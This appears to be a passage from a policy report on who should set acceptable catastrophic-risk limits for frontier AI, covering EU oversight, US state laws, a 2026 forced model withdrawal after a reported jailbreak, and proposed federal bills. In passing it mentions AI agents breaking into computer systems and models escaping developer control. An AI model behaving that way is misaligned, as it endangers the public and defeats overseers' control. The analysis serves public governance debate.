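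**Competence.** In June the Commission appointed a panel of 60 independent experts to advise the AI Office (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The office's own safety team had only 38 people in July. An open letter from civil society groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, warned that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and that the EU needs more capacity to verify them.

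**Interest.** The Commission does not profit when a model goes on sale, but it wants more AI in European industry and faces pressure from Washington. When it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened "a very big price". A regulator that expects retaliation may tolerate looser criteria than it otherwise would.

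**Public reasons.** Companies give the AI Office their reasons almost without redaction, which is an improvement on voluntary frameworks. The public gets less, because the Code asks for published summaries only where they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and companies may remove sensitive material. The office also doesn't have to explain a decision not to object, so if it stays silent about a company's criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether it found them sound or has not examined them.

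The AI Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Businesses that build products on someone else's model have the strongest procedural right. If one makes a formal complaint that leads to proceedings, the Commission must hear its views before closing the case. The regulation gives no equivalent right to residents who fear a catastrophe such as a pandemic.

### People outside Europe

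A catastrophe caused by an AI model could kill people anywhere, but only about one person in 18 lives in the EU. The Act refers to risks "at Union level". A model that helped criminals shut down Nigeria's power grid might not pose such a risk, and Nigerians don't elect anyone who oversees the AI Office.

European review can still protect people outside Europe. If the AI Office makes a company strengthen its filters and the company uses the same filters everywhere, people in Lagos benefit too. The Georgetown research centre CSET suggested that the chapter might indicate the norms that will shape expectations of developers worldwide. But a company could also keep a model out of Europe and sell it elsewhere, and Europeans would still be exposed to any pandemic the model helped to start.

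The EU also has more authority to refuse a risk than to accept one. It may bar a dangerous model from its own market on behalf of its residents, and other countries remain free to decide differently for their own markets. But when it allows a model that could endanger everyone, it can consent only for its own residents. A company that has satisfied the AI Office therefore still lacks permission from most of the people it puts at risk.

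The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, is seeking an international agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU has also backed a plan by Finland and Norway, with 20 other signatories, for an international body to monitor AI safety. Such a body could tell governments outside Europe what risks they face, but a mandate to monitor would not let it set a limit on those risks for them.

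## The United States in 2026: government intervention without a published standard

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models and pressed OpenAI to limit the release of another. It has not published the level of risk that justified either step. It had no law comparable to the EU's, which gives the EU's AI Office powers over frontier models. By early December 2026 the AI Office had not used those powers to block a model. Several American states have passed laws on catastrophic AI risk, but these laws do not define an unacceptable level of risk.

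### State laws that require disclosure

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection adds that the harm must arise from a single incident of a listed kind, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

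Suppose a model helps 100 criminals make chemical weapons, and each kills ten people in a separate attack. The attacks kill 1,000 people in total, but no single incident kills more than 50, so they might fall outside the definition.

California's SB 53 specifies how bad a harm must be, but not how likely it may be. Britain's guideline for major industrial sites also starts at 50 deaths, but it adds a maximum frequency. In Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the lawyer Michael Borgia points out that the words "foreseeable" and "material", which appear in both California's and New York's laws, give companies flexibility. They can set aside risks they can plausibly call unforeseeable or immaterial.

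Under California's SB 53, a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that explains how it sets its own capability thresholds, and must then follow it. With each new model, it must summarise its assessment of the catastrophic risks. Only the state's attorney general can sue a company for breaking these rules. A developer could publish a framework that tolerates a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe, follow it and release the model without violating SB 53.

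New York came closer to setting a limit when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025. The signed text required developers to prevent unreasonable risks of critical harm, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. According to Cybersecurity Law Report, developers also had to have safeguards against such risks in place before deploying a frontier model.

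The ban on releasing unreasonably risky models was therefore still in the act when the governor signed it, but the 2026 amendment apparently removed it. The amendment brought the act close to California's law. It adopted the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act now takes effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists what every frontier developer must publish with a new model, including its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, but New Yorkers could not tell from this information how likely the model is to hurt anyone.

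Under the signed version, a court could have asked whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of 100 deaths was unreasonable, given the model's benefits and the cost of better safeguards. Developers would have had to guess the limit, but a public body would have made the final decision. Under the amended version, a court can ask whether a company made the required disclosures and followed its own framework.

### June: a voluntary order and a forced withdrawal

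On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed the executive order "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". Duque (2026), in *What the new AI cybersecurity order signals for content licensing*, describes it as narrower than many in Washington had expected. The order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release.

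The order expressly created no licensing requirement. The legal journal Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created one through the order, because it cited no statute authorizing such a requirement and Congress had not passed a new statute. Developers had nothing to appeal, since the order did not require them to do anything.

Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department invoked export controls and forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes a "chaotic" federal ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the government apparently acted because Amazon had reported a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. The article found no formal testing process behind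 the decision and no agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous to release.

Export controls are meant to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign countries and their citizens, so they are poorly suited to the danger of jailbreaks. If a jailbreak lets anyone obtain instructions for attacking a power grid, an American extremist can use them as easily as a foreign one. A ban on foreign users would not stop the American, but it would cut off a Canadian hospital that used the model for research.

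Export controls also leave a company with few ways to object. The main export-control statute, passed in 2018, exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies in court. A company can still argue that an order is unconstitutional or goes beyond the statute, but it generally cannot use the simpler argument that officials acted arbitrarily, which was Transformer's complaint about this decision.

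The models became available again on July 1, after 19 days. If the Commerce Department had stated publicly what risk justified the withdrawal, outsiders could have checked whether Anthropic had reduced it. Without a published standard, they could not tell whether the models had become safer or officials had changed their minds.

The government may still have been right to act. When a jailbreak exposes a dangerous ability in a model that people are already using, waiting for a hearing could be reckless. But officials can explain an emergency decision as they make it. When the FAA grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, its order cited new wreckage and satellite-tracking evidence that the two crashes were similar.

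On June 26, two weeks after the Anthropic ban, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small number of organisations vetted by the federal government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes this restriction to pressure from the administration. Because OpenAI gave way to pressure, neither the company nor a customer left off the list had a formal order to challenge. Stratfor warns that such limits could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals. These possible effects matter in deciding whether a risk is acceptable, but the public cannot see whether officials considered them.

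### A framework the public cannot read

In early August the administration reportedly finished the framework the June order called for, but declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The same month, the advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote that the administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". In October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* also concluded that the United States had a licensing system in practice. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

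A voluntary review can work like a licence because of what happened in June. A developer that fears losing a model after launch will submit the next one beforehand and wait for officials to approve it, even though no law requires it to. It will also struggle to design safeguards that satisfy the officials if it does not know what they are looking for.

Nobody outside the process can be sure which models it covers, either. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* discusses one common trigger, the computing power used in training. Officials can measure it before training starts, but a developer can stay just below the threshold or cheaply add dangerous abilities afterwards. The article therefore recommends using any trigger, public or classified, only to choose which models to examine. Officials would still have to decide how much risk to accept from those models.

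The framework leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Officials could hold back an American company's closed model because of an ability that a Chinese open model already offers or will soon offer. Britain's AI Security Institute put the gap in hacking skills at only months. A delay of a few months might still be valuable, for example if it gives hospitals and banks time to fix their software. If officials had to publish their reasons, they would need to explain why the delay was worthwhile.

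There are sensible arguments for some secrecy. A published test could show attackers which weaknesses worry the government most, and developers could train their models to pass it. But the government can publish a limit and keep the test secret. American nuclear regulators, for example, publish their safety goals but not the details of plant security.

The Supreme Court considered a similar problem in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). A cinema owner had been convicted of showing a film without submitting it to the state's censors, who conceded that they would have approved it. The Court overturned the conviction because the system made exhibitors prove that a film deserved a licence and did not assure them of a prompt decision by a judge. The ruling may not apply to AI, since whether releasing a model counts as speech is unsettled. But the Court identified a danger in any licensing system, which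 is that an official's first decision is in practice final if challenging a refusal takes too long.

### The September accord and the December deadlines

On September 29, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the accord asks companies to commission outside safety checks and to track risks while they train and deploy models. It has no legal force and sets no sanctions. A White House task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, handles the government's side. It adopted its charter in October, Gold reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026).

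The accord originally had no dates. The task force and the companies agreed on some at a meeting on December 3, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

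The White House wants the controls to stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The controls are a response to the summer's break-ins by AI agents. They are to cover "critical areas", but Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that nobody has defined these areas. Companies face no penalty for missing a deadline, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

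The auditors also lack a public standard to audit against. A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against accounting rules that the company did not write, whereas the accord leaves each developer to adopt its own minimum standards. Suppose a developer's standard allows its agents one unauthorised login attempt per 10,000 tasks, and customers run 50 million tasks a day. The agents could then make

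50,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 5,000

attempts a day without breaching the standard. An auditor could confirm the rate but would have no rule under which 5,000 was too many.

The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to avoid offending it. Boeing's representatives were in a similar position, but the FAA had at least set the limit they were supposed to apply.

### A self-regulator without a supervisor

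Three of the companies that signed the accord also want to create a standards body. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, proposed one in July (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokerage firms fund to oversee their own industry under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). On September 15, OpenAI said it was working on such a body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

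The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported later that month that the three companies would now go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

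| | FINRA | Standards Authority, as planned in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves its rules | The SEC, usually after public comment | No public body |
| Who must join | Most brokerage firms that deal with the public | No law requires any developer to join |
| What it can do to a firm that breaks the rules | Fine, suspend or expel it | Not announced |
| Where a punished firm can appeal | The SEC, then a federal court | Not announced |

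Brokers propose rules through FINRA, but a public agency ratifies and can change them. Without that step, the Standards Authority would let developers agree on a limit for everyone else. It could still help, because a shared standard would make it harder for one company to attract customers by being careless. Certified auditors might also be more independent than auditors each company picks freely.

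The developers first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. They could start their own body now and accept a public supervisor later. For brokers, the public supervisor came first. Congress passed the law putting their associations under the SEC in 1938, and they founded FINRA's predecessor the following year. Congress could build on a developers' body that was already running, but the developers could also cite it as a reason not to create a public regulator.

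### The nonprofits' lawsuit

On November 12 four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) invokes a California law that lets private plaintiffs ask a judge to stop unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint challenges. Two are building AI that improves itself and building AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. The other three are deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, systems that hack other people's computers and systems that can escape their developers' control.

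The nonprofits also call this conduct a public nuisance, which Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) explains as harm to public health and enjoyment. Nuisance law traditionally covers dangers such as a factory polluting a town's air, so it suits risks imposed on the public better than a law about customers would.

To sue under the unfair competition law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. But a resident who fears dying in a pandemic and has lost no money or property could not bring this claim.

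Much of the complaint consists of the companies' own warnings. It quotes Sam Altman saying in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", and Dario Amodei putting the chance that things go "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. It also cites Anthropic's warning in its prospectus that harm from an AI catastrophe might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover.

These statements are good evidence that the companies knew about the danger, but weaker evidence of how much of it each defendant causes. Amodei's 25 percent estimate is about the future of AI as a whole, which also depends on other developers and on governments, so a judge could not use it to determine how much risk Anthropic's next model would add.

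The nonprofits want the judge to stop the five companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best they had on the day of filing. They also want to bar AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones, EconoTimes reports. An advantage of the first request is that nobody needs to estimate the probability of catastrophe. But it would let a company keep selling a dangerous existing model while forbidding a slightly more capable one with much better safeguards. It would also leave every other developer free to continue.

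In court, unlike under the secret federal framework, both sides could present evidence, the judge would have to explain the decision, and a higher court could review it. But one county judge, with no testing staff, would be deciding a question that affects people everywhere. California courts sometimes decline such cases because deciding them would mean settling complex policy questions that belong to the legislature. By mid-November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

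Other plaintiffs have asked for narrower limits. In September Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. In October eight states sued the company, and Claims Journal reports that they want it barred from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the models share human values. According to Bot Mutiny, a separate lawsuit accuses four developers of illegally agreeing to slow AI down. Judges may therefore have to consider whether companies are taking too much risk, and also whether agreements between them to reduce it are legal.

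### The five tests for an elected government

Americans elected the president whose officials intervened in June, so the administration can claim to represent them in a way that no developer can. But an election does not give a president every power voters might want the government to have. The FAA can ground an aircraft because Congress gave it that power. Congress has debated several AI bills but has not yet given any agency the power to license models, so the administration has relied on export law and informal pressure.

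The government's competence is also doubtful. The federal testing centre has a small budget and has repeatedly changed leaders, and it is unclear how much its work influenced the June decisions. The government would not earn anything from releasing Fable 5, but it had other interests, since it wants American companies to stay ahead of China and was already in conflict with Anthropic. Transformer found it hard to tell whether officials imposed the June ban for safety or to crush a company they disliked. A published limit would help the government show that it would have treated any other developer the same way.

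Anthropic, which publishes partly redacted Risk Reports, does better at giving the public its reasons than the government that overruled it. The administration has published neither a risk limit nor a method for judging whether a model exceeds it.

An election is a poor way to review the administration's decision to let the models return. Voters in 2028 will judge the government on everything it has done, without knowing what risk it accepted in that decision. Foreigners have even less recourse. The June ban cut off their access to Fable 5 because of their nationality, and they bear any catastrophic risk from American models without a vote on the officials who approve those models.

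## Proposals for a US regulator that would set, approve or veto risk levels

Congress could replace the administration's secret framework with a law that specifies who may stop a model and on what grounds. Members of Congress and Anthropic drafted several such proposals in 2026, which differ widely in how much power they would give the government. A public authority could set the risk limit itself or approve one that a company proposes. It could also leave the decision to companies but veto any release it finds unacceptable. Under the weakest option, the authority would have to persuade a court to block the release.

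### One model under four designs

Suppose a developer and government testers agree that releasing the developer's newly finished model would create a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people. The expected toll is ten deaths a year, and the chance of an attack within ten years is about 1 percent. They also agree that the model would speed up medical research enough to save 200 lives a year.

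| Power of the state | Who decides whether the risk is acceptable | Main evidence | Who must prove their case | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the limit | Congress or an agency, in advance and for every developer | The developer's tests, which the agency checks | The developer | The developer, if the agency finds the model over the limit |
| Ratify a company's limit | The agency, after the company proposes a limit | The company's reasons for its limit, and its tests | The developer | The developer after a refusal, and possibly the public after an approval |
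| Veto a release | The company, unless the agency objects | The agency's tests and outside evaluators' reports | The agency | The developer |
| Ask a court to block it | The company, unless a judge intervenes | Testimony from both sides' experts | The government | Either side |

Britain's limit for major industrial accidents is 1 in 5,000 a year. If Congress applied that limit to AI, the model's risk would be five times too high, and the developer would have to make the model safer or keep it off the market, no matter how many patients it could help.

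Under ratification, the developer could propose a limit of 1 in 1,000 and cite the 200 lives saved. The agency might agree, or it might object that the patients who benefit are not the people who would die. If it agreed, others could contest the approval, much as neighbours of a proposed nuclear reactor can request a hearing before the NRC grants a licence.

An agency with only a veto can accept a risk by doing nothing, and the people exposed to it would find that hard to challenge. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution wanted the Food and Drug Administration to act against the drugs used in lethal injections. The Supreme Court held that courts should generally not review an agency's decision not to enforce the law.

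If the law covered only imminent dangers and required a court order, the government would probably lose. The chance of an attack in the next month is only about 1 in 12,000, so a judge could accept every estimate and still find that the danger isn't imminent.

The burden of proof matters even more when the evidence is poor. Suppose the limit was a yearly chance of attack of 1 in 5,000, and the testers could say only that the model's risk was between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000. Neither the developer nor the government could prove whether the model was within the limit. The model would stay off the market if the developer had to prove that it was, and go on sale if the government had to prove that it wasn't.

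### Anthropic's framework of June 2026

In June, Amodei proposed a regulator modelled on the FAA. He compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and wrote that the government should block or reverse the release of any model that does not meet high safety standards. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* that his ideas went far beyond anything then under serious consideration in Washington.

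*Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) would cover large developers whose models take more than a set amount of computing power to train. These developers would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. An independent evaluator would see the developer's unredacted risk report and publish a review saying whether it agreed with the developer's assessment of each risk.

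Anthropic's framework only partly resembles aviation regulation, because it requires no certificate before release and sets no numerical limit like the FAA's. An agency could act if an assessment found that a developer's models posed "a significant risk of catastrophic harm", but the framework does not define "significant". Evaluators might disagree about whether a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 qualifies.

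Anthropic offered legislators several enforcement options without choosing between them. The agency might be able to ban further releases on its own authority, or it might have to sue. One optional safeguard would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk, so it could not act if the developer and its evaluator both called the risk low, even if government testers disagreed.

### The leaked bill of October

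On October 16, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

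The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block the model (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). The judge would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the bill did not also require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. In the example, the judge would have to consider the 200 patients but would not be required to consider the 10,000 possible victims.

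Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Anthropic had warned about this danger in its June framework, calling it "evaluator shopping".

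The bill would also override state laws on frontier AI and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. In June, Anthropic had said Congress should override state laws only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework, a condition the bill did not meet. According to Hashim, the bill did not allow the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so any stricter national limit would have needed another act of Congress.

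Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the draft in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the draft did not include everything the company wanted, and that some of its newer ideas were not ready to become law. He promised to revise the section on state laws. He also said the harm threshold came from California law. But California uses that threshold to decide which risks a company must assess and disclose, whereas the draft used it to limit what the government could block.

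Cimino also said that the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse, and compared the court procedure to emergency orders in workplace safety. Mowshowitz replied that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards. The comparison is also weak because workplace regulators can set binding limits, for example on how much asbestos workers may breathe, and need emergency orders only for dangers that those limits fail to prevent. The draft gave the Commerce Department no power to set binding limits.

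Hashim thinks the draft came from a company that wanted to protect itself after "a capricious executive branch" had targeted it. The company's concern is reasonable after the forced withdrawal in June, and a court would at least have made officials produce evidence. But Cimino said the bill would leave the government's export controls in place, so officials could have avoided the court by using the same power they used in June.

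### The principles of November 30

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei published five principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes. They are much stricter than the draft:

- Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test every frontier model.
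- Evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A "speed limit" would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a new model could help build its successor.
- The law would moderate how fast AI advances across the industry.

The government could block a model that posed "an unacceptable risk to the public", without having to show that the danger was imminent. It could also stop training and internal use, so in the example it could intervene before the developer had a finished model that someone might steal. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" for these decisions, which suggests that an agency would decide first and a court would then review the decision.

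Anthropic had therefore moved from proposing a court order to proposing a veto, but it had not proposed a public risk limit, because the principles do not define "unacceptable". The waiting period is closer to a fixed public rule, since an inspector does not need to estimate the chance of a catastrophe to check whether a company waited.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei writes that AI is surpassing human abilities in one field after another, and that companies need to slow down enough to steer safely. Cimino had already said in October that Anthropic was working out whether its ideas about pace could become law. The new principles also followed criticism of the draft and the Democrats' election victory, but neither Amodei's explanation nor Cimino's shows that these caused the change.

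### The FRONTIER Act

The main rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, is older than Anthropic's draft. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the House on July 23 with two more sponsors from each party, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026).

*The Great American AI Act* (2026), a June discussion draft from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, would define when a catastrophic risk is acceptable, which the laws in California and the EU do not. A developer would have to reduce the risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh it, taking into account how likely and how large each is.

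If officials counted only expected deaths, the imagined model would pass easily, with 200 lives saved against ten lost. It would still pass if the attack killed 190,000 people:

1/1,000 × 190,000 = 190 expected deaths a year.

Like Anthropic's own risk-benefit test, the standard therefore sets no upper limit on risk. Congress would have decided that large enough benefits can justify any catastrophic risk. Hansson's objection to judging rare catastrophes by expected deaths also applies here.

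*The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes a bill under which large developers would write and publish their own frameworks, including thresholds for catastrophic risk. The very largest would also have to hire licensed private organisations to assess them. A senior Commerce Department official would license these verifiers and write minimum requirements for the frameworks. This resembles ratification, except that a private organisation, supervised by the government, would judge whether a company's framework was adequate.

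Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, prefers this arrangement to writing technical standards into law, because verifiers can adapt as testing improves. Fathom, an advocacy group, adds that the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved unreliable. Both arguments support flexible tests but give no reason for the limit itself to be flexible. American aviation rules have long kept a single limit on catastrophic failures while engineers changed how they test for them.

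The bill also includes a veto for emergencies. The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary finding. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* says that provisional orders could lapse after about 45 days, and that final orders would generally last up to 90 days but could be renewed. Breaking an order could cost a company up to $10 million per violation per day.

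Anthropic's October draft would leave the model on the market until a judge acted, while the FRONTIER Act would let the secretary stop it at once. But the secretary would have to call the danger imminent, which may be difficult for a risk spread evenly over many years.

### Sanders's proposed ban, and the new Congress

On September 23, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. The ban would cover any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Developers of other advanced AI would have to pause development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and would then need federal approval to deploy their systems. Some violations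 could bring up to 20 years in prison.

By banning superintelligence, Congress itself would decide that no level of risk from it is acceptable. Officials would still have to interpret the ban, because the law would have to distinguish superintelligence from AI systems that already exceed human ability at some tasks.

The imagined model would have to wait for the new department. If that took two years, the delay would avoid 20 expected deaths from an attack but lose 400 lives that the model's research could have saved. On these figures, the pause seems to do more harm than good. Its supporters worry about a different kind of harm, in which humanity permanently loses control and no later benefit can make up for it. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. Amodei, by contrast, considers a halt to AI development neither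 feasible nor desirable.

None of these proposals had become law by early December. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, had hoped that a committee would take up the bill in September and add rules on containing AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In September the bill was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

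Democrats will then control both houses, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, has called AI a top priority. But they will need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override a veto. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the administration to veto whatever Congress passes. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks Republicans may cooperate because they have seen the consequences of doing nothing.

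### Whom researchers would trust to set the limit

None of the American proposals would have a public body set a maximum probability of catastrophe. Many researchers want to give outsiders more say over limits than these proposals would. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, for example, would prefer regulators to define risk thresholds. A regulator could follow their advice by choosing an acceptable level of risk now and using it to set capability thresholds.

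Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, want government, academia and civil society to set and oversee risk thresholds together. The paper summarises their white paper, which recommends thresholds for eight kinds of risk, from weapons of mass destruction to discrimination. One of its main recommendations is a margin of safety for what tests might miss. For example, if evaluators thought their tests could understate a risk tenfold, a regulator with a limit of 1 in 5,000 could require a measured risk below 1 in 50,000.

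They also cite a survey in which AI experts rated thresholds for intolerable risk among the best ways to reduce the largest risks from general-purpose AI. Some commented that such thresholds might work only if legitimate third parties identified them. These comments are about whether thresholds would work as well as who has the right to decide them, and they do not show how many experts held that view.

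Newman and colleagues do not consider a body independent if leading developers provide almost all of its funding. The standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would probably fail that test. But neither independence nor expertise gives a body authority over the public. Academics and civil society can recommend a risk limit and point out when one is too weak, but an elected legislature, or an agency it can overrule, would have to adopt the limit.

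### Capture, delay and favouritism

Regulated companies may gain too much influence over the regulator, a problem known as regulatory capture. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei is proposing rules for a race that his own company is winning. Verifiers can also become too close to the companies that pay them. Boeing's 737 MAX shows how much a regulator can miss when it relies on a company's staff.

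The FRONTIER Act would license verifiers and have Congress's auditors report every year on the verifiers' independence. Anthropic's June framework suggested paying evaluators from a common fund and assigning highly rated ones to developers at random. Random assignment reduces a company's power to choose a friendly evaluator. If one evaluator in five is lenient, a developer that chooses its own can pick the lenient one every time, but a random draw would select it only a fifth of the time.

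A slow agency could keep useful models from the public, so some proposals set a deadline for its review. But a deadline can let models be released without review. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which the federal testing centre must evaluate models before release but cannot block them, and developers may go ahead if the centre misses its deadline. If the centre could finish four reviews in a quarter and developers submitted six models, two could be released unreviewed. The institute suggests that government testers might be faster and more independent than a new private testing industry, since there are only about five leading developers.

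A law could instead extend the deadline when the agency gives a written reason, and let the developer ask a judge to end an unjustified delay. Waiting would still burden developers somewhat, but a staff shortage at the agency would no longer allow an untested model onto the market.

Officials could show political favouritism by blocking one company's model and allowing a similar model from a company they prefer. Anthropic's framework would require the agency to treat models with equivalent capabilities alike, and would give developers a fast appeal to the courts. A judge could also examine the written findings made under the FRONTIER Act.

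These protections would work better with a published limit. If the agency blocked the imagined model for a 1 in 1,000 risk but allowed a rival's model with a 1 in 500 risk of the same attack, the developer could show a court that officials had applied the limit unequally. If the law instead banned "unacceptable" risks without setting a number, the agency could more easily claim that the two cases were different.

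## Asking the public: from the Cambridge DNA board of 1976 to AI polls and assemblies

A legislature that wants to limit catastrophic risk has to find out how much risk its voters will bear. It can learn little about this from election results, because people vote on many issues at once. Governments can ask more directly through a public inquiry (like the one into Sizewell B), an opinion poll, or a citizen panel, in which a small group of ordinary people hear evidence and give a judgment. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked such a panel whether Harvard and MIT should do genetic research that some biologists feared could spread disease.

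### Asilomar, where scientists set their own rules

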